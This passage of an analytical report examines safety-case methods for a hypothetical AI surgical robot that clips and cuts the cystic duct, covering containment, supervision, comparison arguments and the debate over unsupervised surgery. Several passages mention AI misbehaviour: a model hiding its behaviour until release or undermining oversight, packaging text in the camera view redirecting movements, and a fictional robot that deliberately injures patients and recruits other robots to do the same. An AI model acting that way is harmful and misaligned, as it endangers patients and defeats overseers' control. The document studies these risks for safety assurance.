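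Estimates of the work needed to prepare a safety case varied widely. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) puts it at 112 hours per case. One commenter estimated 560 hours for an experienced team, based on 10 hours for each of 56 hazards. Another surveyed manufacturers and got an average of 12.83 person-months, which at 160 hours a month is about 2,050 hours, or 18 times the FDA's figure. The FDA replied that much of the effort goes into finding and controlling hazards, which its rules already required. Part of the difference may therefore be hazard analysis that manufacturers had to do anyway.

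Recall data aren't enough to tell whether the safety cases helped. The most serious recalls of infusion pumps peaked in 2013 and then gradually declined until 2017, according to *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*. But the FDA had also started inspecting every registered pump manufacturer in late 2011, which may explain some of the decline. Pumps also remained a problem in 2020, when they accounted for 10 of 32 FDA device recalls, according to *Sustained Reduction in Intravenous Pump Turnaround Time Using Lean Methodology*.

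Any safety case, however well argued, will be wrong if it relies on inaccurate performance figures. In a recent recall, the manufacturer BD found that it had overestimated the performance of some tubing sets for its Alaris pump, with deviations most common at very low flow rates and volumes (*FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance*, 2026). BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths by August 2026, but the FDA gave the recall its most serious rating.

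The FDA could draw on years of problem reports when it gave pump makers eight tables of example hazards and causes. Nobody has such a record for foundation models that cut tissue, so the maker of the gallbladder device will find it harder to argue that its list of hazards is complete. That argument belongs in the same file as the ISO 14971 analysis, because guidance from AAMI (2019) treats a medical safety case as a detailed risk management report.

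### Arguing about the model separately

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), from the University of York, is a common starting point for a learned component. The manufacturer takes safety requirements from the analysis of the whole device, assigns some of them to the component, and restates those in measurable terms. The manufacturer then argues that the data, training, tests and installation in the device are each adequate. Habli and colleagues recommend AMLAS for models with a specific purpose, such as a network that identifies pedestrians.

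Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, built on AMLAS to write a safety case for an artificial pancreas, which adjusts insulin automatically. In their design a neural network predicts the patient's glucose, and a separate algorithm uses the prediction to set the dose. They could therefore split the main claim in two:

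- If the predictions are accurate, the dosing algorithm is safe and effective.
- The predictions are accurate enough.

Engineers can check the dosing algorithm without understanding the network. The network must satisfy rules from physiology, such as that insulin lowers glucose and that glucose can't change faster than the body allows. Bagheri and colleagues checked such rules with formal verification, which uses mathematics to cover a whole range of inputs instead of a sample. They also marked where the maker must decide whether the safety argument is about one patient or a population, since people differ in their sensitivity to insulin.

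Their main accuracy requirement is weaker because it limits only the average error. If 99 predictions are wrong by 5 milligrams per decilitre and one is wrong by 200, the average error is just 6.95, but the dose based on that one prediction could be dangerous. They also did not develop the argument about installing the network in the device.

AMLAS is harder to apply to the gallbladder device, starting with the step of assigning safety requirements to components. The safety filter is responsible for keeping the 2-millimetre margin, and the lock on the scissors is responsible for preventing a cut until every clip is secure. The model's remaining requirement is to clip the right tube. The maker can write this requirement only as a permitted error rate, and can't divide it between recognising the duct and moving to it, because one network does both.

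The split would be possible if the model only marked the tube on the image and left conventional software to plan and carry out the movement. Engineers could then check the claim that the clip goes where the mark is, and the model's safety case would only have to cover the mark. The gallbladder device does part of this by proposing a clip position before it moves, but its model also generates the movement, so approving a correct position does not guarantee that the clip will go there. Formal verification would help little with the mark, because no simple rule like "insulin lowers glucose" defines what a cystic duct looks like, and current methods work far better on small networks than on one with billions of weights.

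The maker can document its own demonstrations, including how many show short ducts and who checked them, but not the internet images and text that another company used to train the original model. Its data argument therefore covers only the last part of the training. The maker should state in the safety case that the rest is unknown, and rely more on tests. Some test scenes should come from operations recorded after the original model's training ended, because those recordings cannot have been in its training data.

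### Arguing about the whole device

Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), also from York, is a better fit. The maker argues that it understands the hazards in the device's setting and has adequate controls, such as redundancy, monitoring and human oversight. The setting must be well described, as it is for the gallbladder device, which is limited to one operation on one robot and has a list of excluded patients. The maker doesn't need to understand the network, because a speed limit, for example, works equally well whatever issues the command. SACE helps less when the same image misleads the model, the monitor and the surgeon.

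UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, also covers the whole system. Bagheri and colleagues compared several safety standards and an FDA guideline, and found that only UL 4600 addressed the evaluation of machine learning for autonomous vehicles. The maker writes a safety case and checks it against long lists of topics and common mistakes. The standard does not prescribe a design, so it could accommodate a VLA.

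However, UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive without a person supervising, while the gallbladder device depends on a surgeon's approvals. The standard's lists also cover roads rather than tissue. Its practice of linking claims to measurements taken after release would still transfer well. For example, if surgeons start rejecting more of the device's proposals, this should count against the claim that the model recognises the duct, as well as triggering the return to an earlier version.

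### Adding an argument about the general-purpose model

The balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) argument from Habli and colleagues has a separate part for general-purpose models, which covers the risks of particular capabilities and the safeguards against them. The evidence for this part includes capability tests, independent audits and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Other parts use SACE for the wider system and AMLAS for models built for one purpose. In the ethics part, the safety-case author weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness.

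A surgical VLA needs the safety arguments for both general-purpose and single-purpose models. Its vision-language model is general-purpose because its developer did not build it for surgery. Training on gallbladder operations gives the VLA a single purpose, but it may keep other abilities, such as reading. The maker therefore has to test whether words on packaging in the camera's view can change its movements. The early templates that Habli and colleagues cite for general-purpose models deal with very different dangers, such as a model that hides its behaviour until release or undermines oversight.

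Tests cannot establish that a model has no harmful abilities beyond those tested for. The maker can more easily support the claim that the device won't act on such an ability, because the software accepts only a few commands and blocks movement outside the operating envelope. However, something the model learned elsewhere could still influence a permitted movement.

The device maker has an advantage over the model's developer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide safety engineering into eight steps. The first five run from describing the environment to checking that the safety requirements cover every hazard. They argue that the developer of a foundation model can hardly do these steps without knowing where people will use it. The maker of the gallbladder device knows the operation, the robot and the users, but has difficulty with the later steps of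 specifying how the model works and showing that it meets the safety requirements.

### Patterns from self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide the closest published example of a safety case for a vision-language-action (VLA) model. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) studied SimLingo, which drives a simulated car and takes instructions in ordinary language. They wrote two patterns, which are reusable pieces of argument with blanks to fill in. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts suitable ones. The person writing a safety case applies each pattern to situations such as overtaking, reversing or waiting at an intersection.

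To find the dangerous instructions, Yu and colleagues used a hazard analysis from the car industry that rates how severe, likely and controllable each event is. They extended it with "safe events", which record what should happen when an instruction is harmless. A surgical device needs both patterns too, because one that refused every command would never cut the wrong duct but would be useless. For the gallbladder device, the pairs might look like this:

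| Command | Reject it when | Accept it when |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the cystic duct | The surgeon's mark is on the common bile duct | The mark is on the cystic duct |
| Clip the cystic artery | Blood hides the artery | The view is clear again |
| Cut the cystic duct | One clip has not closed | All three clips have closed |

The command is worded the same in both columns, so the device has to decide from the anatomy. The same is true of driving, where "reverse" is dangerous only if something is behind the car. But the simulator records exactly where every car and pedestrian is, which makes the car's decisions easy to score. In a real operation, surgeons may disagree about which tube is which.

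The evidence transfers to surgery less well than the structure does. The SimLingo safety case limits its main claim to driving in the simulator. A surgical safety case limited to simulation would support further research, but not use on patients.

### Starting from reasons for doubt

Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, has stricter rules for the argument. It allows only five kinds of step, such as dividing a claim into parts, and the smaller claims generally have to guarantee the larger one. For example, the four-line safety case for the gallbladder device listed wrong cuts, leaking clips and torn tissue as the causes of serious harm. Under Assurance 2.0, it would also need to show that nothing else at this step of the operation can cause serious harm. An author who tried to show this might notice that the list omits burns from electrical arcing.

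The author also has to record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. One defeater for the gallbladder device's clip tests is that pig ducts are easier to see than human ducts surrounded by fat. The author must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk before the safety case is finished. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that an assessor with the same doubt can read the answer.

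Evidence has to distinguish the claim from its alternatives. As described earlier, the model might not recognise the cystic duct at all, but simply clip whichever tube the surgeon holds taut. An assessor can compare the two explanations with

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true / chance if the alternative is true).

Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the model recognises ducts or that it relies on a shortcut, clipping whichever tube the surgeon is holding. In ordinary scenes the surgeon is holding the correct tube, so both explanations predict a correct clip equally often. The likelihood ratio is 1, and even 2,000 correct clips would leave the assessor at 50%. Now suppose someone deliberately presents the wrong tube. If a model that recognises ducts would refuse 95% of the time, and one that relies on the shortcut only 5%, a single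 refusal multiplies the odds of duct recognition by 19 and raises the assessor's confidence to 95%. One well-chosen test can therefore provide more evidence than thousands of routine ones, although the assessor should repeat it with different anatomy.

Assurance 2.0 makes few assumptions about how the model works, but its standard of proof is very high. The author should be unable to think of any new information that would change the conclusion. The maker might approach this standard for the speed limit, but not for the claim that the model recognises the cystic duct, because the next unusual patient could prove it wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby say that random testing and red teaming give very low confidence in foundation models, and they recommend adding a well-verified guard or a different second system. Using Assurance 2.0 would show the maker that its claim about anatomy is weak, but strengthening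 that claim would take better evidence or a different design.

The method also directs attention to the list of hazards, and experience in aviation supports this focus. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft resulted from failing to verify that the software met its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves. For example, before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

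### Evidence that expires

A safety case applies to one version of a device. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists updates outside the owner's control as one reason traditional safety cases are insufficient for AI. Even a maker that runs its own copy of the model has to decide after each planned update which evidence is still valid.

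Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose linking each claim to the source of its evidence and recording how much work it would take to replace. When the system changes, engineers classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, then decide which evidence to replace first. The same approach could apply to the gallbladder device after its model is retrained:

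| Evidence | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance and speed limit | Valid | They do not depend on the model |
| Time from pressing the pedal to stopping | Valid | The pedal bypasses the model |
| Clips closing fully on tissue | Uncertain | The model may approach the tube at a different angle |
| Rate of wrong-tube proposals | Invalid | The new model may choose differently |
| Share of wrong proposals the monitor catches | Invalid | The new model may make different mistakes |
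| Share of wrong proposals surgeons miss | Uncertain | New mistakes may be harder to see |

The last two rows are easy to overlook because neither the monitor nor the surgeons have changed. But the maker measured both rates on the old model's mistakes, so it needs to collect mistakes from the new model and measure the rates again.

Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research that found safety cases costly to maintain and the mostly manual processes prone to error. Their software automatically updates part of the argument when the results of mathematical checks change. They demonstrated it on the design of a robot that inspects a nuclear store, not on a learned controller. Similar software could insert a new success rate into the gallbladder device's safety case, but people would still have to judge whether the test scenes resemble future patients.

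### The dispute over frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also begun to use safety cases. Two papers from 2026 differ on how much these safety cases should keep from those in older industries.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases rely on a precise specification and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover many of an AI system's abilities only after training it. They propose reusable templates with a catalogue of types of claim, argument and evidence. In one of their patterns, for systems whose outputs have no agreed correct answer, the developer argues that the AI adds little risk compared with the people or system it would replace.

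In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that much of the work on frontier AI safety cases uses the term without following the practice behind it. They object mainly that developers build a model, test it, and then argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers instead base the argument on decisions they made throughout development to reduce danger, with testing as one part of it. The paper also criticises a published template for supporting a claim directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. It adds that if frontier developers adopt none of the established techniques, the use of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust the new ones.

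This criticism is aimed mainly at earlier work on frontier models. It applies less to the templates from Lee, Zhu and colleagues, which safety-case writers start using at the design stage and update as results arrive. The critics also have methods of their own to recommend, including the BIG argument, which Habli helped develop. Templates are also consistent with established practice, since the FDA encourages pump makers to reuse the structure of earlier safety cases, as long as they check that it suits the new pump.

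Feakins and colleagues' criticism applies most strongly to the original vision-language model, the part of the gallbladder device that its maker did not build. The maker can explain its decisions about the robot, the software and the surgical demonstrations, but for the model it has little more than tests of a finished product. Comparing the device with existing practice would not solve this problem, and the comparison would need a fair reference, such as the 0.3% injury rate chosen earlier.

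### Confirmation bias

A more general objection to all these methods is that the writer of a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe, and may then look only for evidence that supports it. Leveson, who developed STPA, is a prominent critic on this point. This bias could enter through Yu and colleagues' procedure for building a driving safety case. The writer searches the system's documents for evidence to support each of the most detailed claims, but no step requires a search for evidence against them. Yu and colleagues do note that these claims can help reveal safety problems that still need work.

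Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, who argues that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This is a good answer for a team that starts its safety case early, but not for one that writes it a month before submission.

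Bloomfield and Rushby agree that confirmation bias and complacency are the main dangers, and defeaters are one of their safeguards against both. They also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. For the gallbladder device, the maker could give a few surgeons and engineers a month with the robot and ask them to make it propose clipping the common bile duct. These testers should not report to the people who built the device, and the maker could pay them for each failure they find.

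A maker listing defeaters may include only the doubts it knows how to answer. It can test for this by asking an independent team to write its own list without seeing the first. Suppose the maker lists 40 doubts and the independent team lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The maker has found two-thirds of the other team's doubts. If it found the same share of all doubts, the total is about 60. The two teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 are still missing. The number missing is probably higher, because both teams will tend to think of the obvious doubts and overlook the same obscure ones.

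## Four arguments for letting the model act, tested on one operation

The maker can now write the safety case itself, starting with a top-level claim that an assessor can test:

*Within its operating envelope, and with a trained surgeon at the console, version 1.0 of the device injures a bile duct in at most 0.1% of operations when it clips and cuts the cystic duct and artery. It causes no more serious harm of other kinds than a surgeon doing the same step by hand.*

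The 0.1% is a third of the reference rate, and the surgeon's own part of the operation accounts for the rest. Bleeding, leaking clips and torn tissue need their own arguments, but operating on the wrong duct is the hardest hazard to deal with. The maker can argue that the model rarely errs (competence), that verified limits keep its errors from doing harm (containment), that a surgeon approves or stops each critical act (supervision), or that patients do no worse than they would otherwise (comparison).

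### Competence

A maker can test one model on more scenes than a surgeon sees in a career, and every robot then runs the same weights. The argument needs three subclaims: the model picks the right tube, the clip goes where the model proposed, and the test scenes resemble future patients. Silent running can support the first, and trials on tissue can support the second. To support the third, the maker has to compare the anatomy in its test scenes with hospital records.

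A hostile reviewer would first question the test scenes. *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (Way, Stewart and colleagues, 2003) analysed 252 injuries from keyhole gallbladder removals. In 61% of them, the surgeon had mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct, cleared it of surrounding tissue and deliberately cut it. Clearing away more tissue made the duct look more like the cystic duct, because it then moved with the gallbladder.

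The gallbladder device starts work after this dissection. In the most dangerous operations, the surgeon would therefore already have neatly exposed the common bile duct and presented it as the cystic duct. A model that had learned the shortcut described earlier, clipping whichever tube the surgeon presents, would clip the wrong duct.

The staged wrong-tube scenes recommended earlier could answer this objection. Recordings of real injuries would be better, but they are scarce. Way and colleagues had videotapes of only 22 of their 252 cases. Competence can't support the top-level claim today because no test of this kind appears to have been published for a surgical foundation model, and GR00T-H's poor results at cutting thread leave the claim about accurate movement unsettled too.

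### Containment

Containment works even if the model is poor. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a system with two channels. One is complex, so engineers can claim only that it is fairly reliable. The other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain why this helps. The assessor can multiply the complex channel's failure rate by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, because a perfect channel never fails and an imperfect one, at worst, fails whenever the complex one does. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates wouldn't be safe, because the channels may not fail independently.

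Suppose the model requests a dangerously fast movement in 1 operation in 200, and the assessor is 99% confident that the speed limiter has no fault. The chance that such a movement reaches the patient is then at most 1/200 × 1/100, or 1 in 20,000 operations.

The subclaims are that the limits are correct, that the code enforces them, that the sensors are accurate enough, and that the device has a safe state to enter when it reaches a limit. Proofs, code review and fault injection can already supply most of the evidence. *SSP* adds a reason to combine a filter with a learned controller: purely rule-based robots often have to be so cautious that they fail at the task.

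The reviewer's first objection is that a slow, gentle clip on the common bile duct doesn't break any limit. Any check that can tell the ducts apart is too complex to be plausibly perfect. A check with fluorescent dye is the best candidate, but the maker would have to show that it doesn't fail in the same scenes as the model.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) proposes a way to test for this in driverless freight trains that use two separate image classifiers. The method identifies the pixels that determined each classifier's answer and tests whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent. If they are, it treats missed obstacles as independent and multiplies the two miss rates. A maker could try this with the normal and dye images, but it would have to include many difficult scenes, because independence on clear images is little evidence of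 independence when thick fat hides the ducts in both.

The dye check also must not use the model's outline of the duct, even if that would make the check faster. *Synergistic Simplex* proves that a safety layer can use results from a learned layer and keep its guarantee if those results are independent of the function it protects, but the outline would not be independent of that function.

### Supervision

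Supervision is most convincing when the surgeon approves actions rather than having to react quickly. The surgeon must have enough information and time to judge a proposal, be free to refuse it, and actually refuse most wrong proposals. *Beyond Automation* makes a similar point about the EU's AI Act, arguing that a clinician who lacks knowledge, authority, time, information or independence cannot meaningfully supervise a system. The device's two approvals provide time and authority, but only the simulator tests described earlier can show whether surgeons refuse wrong proposals.

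The reviewer could cite *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), in which 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%, and the participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants reported noticing that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes.

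In the last block the AI was always wrong, so 58% accuracy means participants overruled it 58% of the time. This is weak evidence for an assumption that surgeons catch half of a model's errors, because guessing between the two possible answers would also give 50%. Every block also used the same ten recordings, so in the last block the AI was wrong on the easy ones as well as the hard ones. A surgical model's errors would probably cluster in scenes that are hard for surgeons too.

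The experiment also casts doubt on a safeguard recommended earlier, in which the surgeon marks the ducts before seeing the model's proposal. Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change it. In the last block they scored 52%, against 65% for the others. The groups were small and the task was not surgery, but the result suggests that a surgeon whose marks conflict with the model's proposal may simply move the marks to match it. When there is a conflict, the device should therefore require the dye check or a second surgeon's opinion before it accepts new marks.

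### Comparison

The comparison argument accepts that surgery is never free of risk. The maker has to show that the device's patients resemble the surgeons' patients, that injuries are counted the same way in both groups, and that the alternative is one patients would really get. The evidence would be a randomised trial of about 12,300 patients, as calculated earlier.

Way and colleagues attributed 97% of the injuries to visual illusions and only 3% to faults in technical skill. A device that detected ducts differently might therefore prevent injuries that better technique would not.

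A reviewer would ask which injury rate the maker is comparing the device with, because the rate depends on what counts as an injury. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* gives rates of 0.15% to 0.36% for major bile duct injuries and 0.4% to 1.5% when the count includes lesser injuries and leaks.

If the device uses dye and the surgeons in the trial don't, the maker may credit the model with a benefit that came from the dye. A fair comparison would give the surgeons the same dye and image checks. The maker also can't claim that this device gives patients access to surgery, because it requires a surgeon in the room. Only a trial can settle the comparison, and an ethics committee would want good evidence from the other arguments before allowing one.

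### What gets past the barriers

Competence determines how often the model sends an unsafe command. Containment by the monitor then stops some of those commands, and supervision by the surgeon stops some of the rest. In the earlier example, the model sent an unsafe command in 1 operation in 200. An unsafe command got past an independent monitor in 1 operation in 2,000, and past a monitor that used the model's camera in 1 in 333. If the surgeon catches half of the commands that get past the monitor, these rates fall to 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 667.

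Even the 1 in 667 figure depends on the surgeon catching half of the commands that the monitor missed. Those commands come mostly from misleading images, which may mislead the surgeon too. In the injuries that Way and colleagues studied, surgeons recognised the problem during the operation in 25% of cases, and early enough to limit the damage in 6%. The sample excludes every operation in which a surgeon noticed the mistake in time to prevent an injury, so these percentages are not catch rates, but they do show how convincing the illusion can be.

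Wrong advice can also cause misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A surgeon who would have identified the duct correctly without the model might therefore approve its wrong proposal.

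Suppose the surgeon still catches half of the errors from other causes but only 10% of those from misleading images. Of every eight unsafe commands, the monitor on the shared camera misses 4.5 caused by misleading images and 0.3 from other causes. The surgeon then misses 4.05 of the first group and 0.15 of the second, for a total of 4.2.

| Barriers after the model | Operations in which an unsafe command gets through |
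|---|---|
| Independent monitor, surgeon catches half | 1 in 4,000 |
| Monitor on the model's camera, surgeon catches half | 1 in 667 |
| Monitor on the model's camera, surgeon misled by the same images | 1 in 381 |
| The same, plus a dye check that catches 80% of what the monitor misses | 1 in 1,905 |

An unsafe command may not injure the patient. The tip may enter the 2-millimetre margin without touching the duct, or the surgeon may remove a misplaced clip before the cut. Surgeons make many errors that do no lasting harm. *Objective assessment of surgical operative performance by observational clinical human reliability analysis* (Tang and Cuschieri, 2020) reviews a study that found 2,242 technical errors in 200 gallbladder removals, or about 11 per operation. If those surgeons injured the bile duct at the reference rate of 0.3%, they made about 3,700 errors for every such injury. In a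 study of rectal surgery in the same review, 60.1% of recorded events had no consequence and 0.1% were life-threatening.

The maker can't apply such an average to the device, because the barriers change the mix of errors. Misleading images cause five of the model's eight unsafe commands, but about 96% of those that get past both the monitor and the surgeon. The commands that get past both are mostly smooth movements to the wrong duct, which are the most likely to injure the patient.

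Suppose 80% of these commands and 20% of the others cause an injury. Without the dye check, the injury rate is (4.05 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2) / 8 / 200, or about 0.20%, twice the 0.1% limit in the top-level claim. With the dye check, it is about 0.04%. To meet the limit, the dye check would have to catch just over half of what the monitor misses.

Reviewers would also have to judge whether a blocked command would have caused an injury, and they may disagree. In *Surgical experience and identification of errors in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Humm, Peckham-Cooper and colleagues, 2023), eight surgeons and trainees looked for errors in nine videos of gallbladder removals. Only the trainees reported clip failures, and trainees and senior surgeons often gave different explanations for the same kind of injury. The maker should therefore have several experienced surgeons judge each blocked command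 independently.

### The assembled case

| Argument | Claim | Evidence needed | First defeater | Status today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The model picks the right tube and clips it accurately | Silent running, staged wrong-tube scenes, trials on tissue | It may clip whichever tube the surgeon presents | Open |
| Containment of movement | No command can exceed the limits on speed and force or cut before the clips are secure | Proofs, code review, injected faults | A sensor may be wrong | Answerable |
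| Containment by anatomy | The dye check blocks most commands to clip the wrong duct | Its catch rate on the model's real errors | Fat may hide the duct from both | Open |
| Supervision | The surgeon refuses enough of the remaining wrong proposals | Simulated operations with unannounced errors | The same view misleads the surgeon | Open, with discouraging evidence |
| Comparison | Patients do no worse than with a surgeon who has the same dye | Randomised trial | The dye may deserve the credit | Open until a trial |

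Containment has two rows because a single row marked "answerable" would hide the main weakness. The maker can show today that the device won't move too fast or cut before the clips are secure, but it can't yet show that the device will leave the common bile duct alone. The top-level claim therefore remains unsupported.

### If no surgeon is present

In the barrier calculation with the dye check, removing the surgeon only slightly increases how often unsafe commands get through, from 1 in 1,905 operations to 1 in 1,667. A surgeon misled by the same images was catching few of them.

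But the calculation covers only one of the surgeon's jobs. Someone also has to expose the duct, control unexpected bleeding and abandon the keyhole approach if necessary. Every safe state described earlier relies on a surgeon to act next. The device can hold a half-closed clip on an artery for a minute, but without a surgeon nobody decides whether to close or release it. The containment argument is therefore much weaker, and the safety case has to rest almost entirely on showing that the model is competent to handle the whole operation and its complications. *At the cutting edge* argues that a surgical team must always be able to take over from an autonomous robot.

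A remote surgeon could restore part of the supervision. Kelly (2026), in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*, reports that companies are preparing for operations by surgeons who are often hundreds of miles from the patient. Such a surgeon could approve each clip and cut, since a short delay does little harm while the device waits. Delaying an emergency stop would be much riskier, and somebody at the bedside would still have to deal with a failed robot.

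### If there is no alternative in an emergency

Comparison is strongest when the patient would otherwise go untreated. Suppose 40 in 100 untreated patients would die or be disabled, and the device would reduce this to 25, including the patients it harms. It could then be worth using even if it seriously injured 5% of patients. By the earlier formula, 59 operations without a serious injury would show that the injury rate is below 5%, so competence still matters but needs far less evidence.

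Gallbladder removal seldom meets this condition, because antibiotics or a drain can often delay the need for surgery until the patient can reach a surgeon. A gallbladder that needs emergency removal is also likely to be inflamed, which puts the operation outside the operating envelope and makes the device's test results a poor guide to how it would perform.

Stroke is a better example. According to ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics*, only 12% of the 335,000 eligible Americans each year receive a thrombectomy, in which a specialist removes a clot from a blood vessel in the brain. More than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that can do it. Without the robot, many of these patients would still have the operation, but later. ARPA-H estimates that every ten minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability, so an hour's transfer would add about 234. A fair comparison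 would weigh the injuries the robot causes against the disability caused by that delay, and would also compare the robot with a remote surgeon operating on patients at their local hospital.

### If the device is a ventilator

For a ventilator, the safety case can rest mostly on containment. The model outputs a few numbers, such as the pressure and rate of breaths, and conventional software can keep each within limits. The software needs lower limits as well as upper ones, because too little air is as dangerous as too much pressure. The ventilator also has a real safe state, the simpler breathing mode mentioned earlier. The limiting software could also be simple enough for the argument from a possibly perfect channel to apply.

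The reviewer would first object that a pressure within the limits, though safe for most patients, may damage one patient's lungs over several days. The maker would need limits for each patient and regular checks by clinicians. Supervision works better for this hazard than for a cut, because staff have hours to notice a trend. They have only minutes if a tube comes loose, so that fault needs an automatic alarm.

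### The dispute over unsupervised surgery

The main published argument for surgery without a supervising surgeon is that it would improve access to operations. ARPA-H wants robots to perform entire interventions "without direct human input" so that patients can have them at the nearest hospital. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) cites a worldwide shortfall of about 143 million operations a year, although it predicts that surgeons will remain supervisors and decision-makers.

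A bolder argument is that supervision may one day make surgery worse. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in General Surgery* suggests that AI could eventually outperform human-led treatment and remove the need for human control. Schlicker and colleagues provide a little support for this, because when their AI was 90% accurate, the people using it were only 81% accurate. No surgical foundation model is close to being clearly better than surgeons, but if one ever were, surgeons who intervened would sometimes injure patients.

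The access argument also depends on cost. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, notes that surgical robots often cost more than $1 million each, plus large maintenance fees. Participants in the Hamlyn Symposium debate said that open models such as GR00T-H might lower prices, but also that equipment and staff costs might keep advanced surgery in wealthy places. A hospital that can't attract a surgeon may also struggle to pay for a robot and the people who maintain it.

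ARPA-H's programme is still far from treating patients without supervision. Its teams have five years to demonstrate fully autonomous interventions, which they may do in realistic models, animals or human cadavers. HospiMedica International's *Robotic System Aims to Expand Access to Stroke Thrombectomy* (2026) describes the work of Philips, one of the funded companies, as support for remote, supervised care.

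Jones and Bramstedt (2026) argue instead that a surgeon in the loop is ethically necessary for now, in *The Bot is Up! The Precautionary Principle and the HOT-Bot Framework*. They base this on the precautionary principle, which they summarise as "better safe than sorry", and illustrate it with two fictional cases. In one, a robot completes its planned task but misses a cancer beside the target while the surgeon is out of the loop. In the other, a robot deliberately cuts a patient's major blood vessels and persuades other robots to do the same, endangering more than 50,000 patients.

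The missed cancer is a good objection to any device that is competent at only one task. The rogue robots are less plausible, but an ordinary faulty update that reached every hospital at once could do as much harm. A fault in a shared model can injure many patients before anyone recognises the pattern, whereas a surgeon's mistake injures one. This is a strong reason to keep local supervision and staged releases. The precautionary principle is less helpful for stroke, because waiting for a surgeon also causes disability and death.

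Other objections concern trust and responsibility. Jacobs argues that patients must know who or what is operating and who is accountable if something goes wrong. One gynaecologist interviewed in *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* wanted robots never to make critical clinical decisions without a physician's approval. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in General Surgery* notes that a court cannot punish a robot, so the people who create or operate it must be held culpable. Legislators could settle this by making manufacturers liable, whereas keeping a surgeon in the room mainly to take the blame would not make the patient safer.

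Patients seem to accept robots more readily than unsupervised decisions. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, 56% of 50 patients were willing to have semi-autonomous surgery, but only 14% were if the robot controlled decisions that could cause a disability. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to keep a high level of control. The sample was small and the choice hypothetical, but a decision to cut a bile duct could cause lasting disability, so few of these patients would be likely to accept a gallbladder device that made that decision alone.
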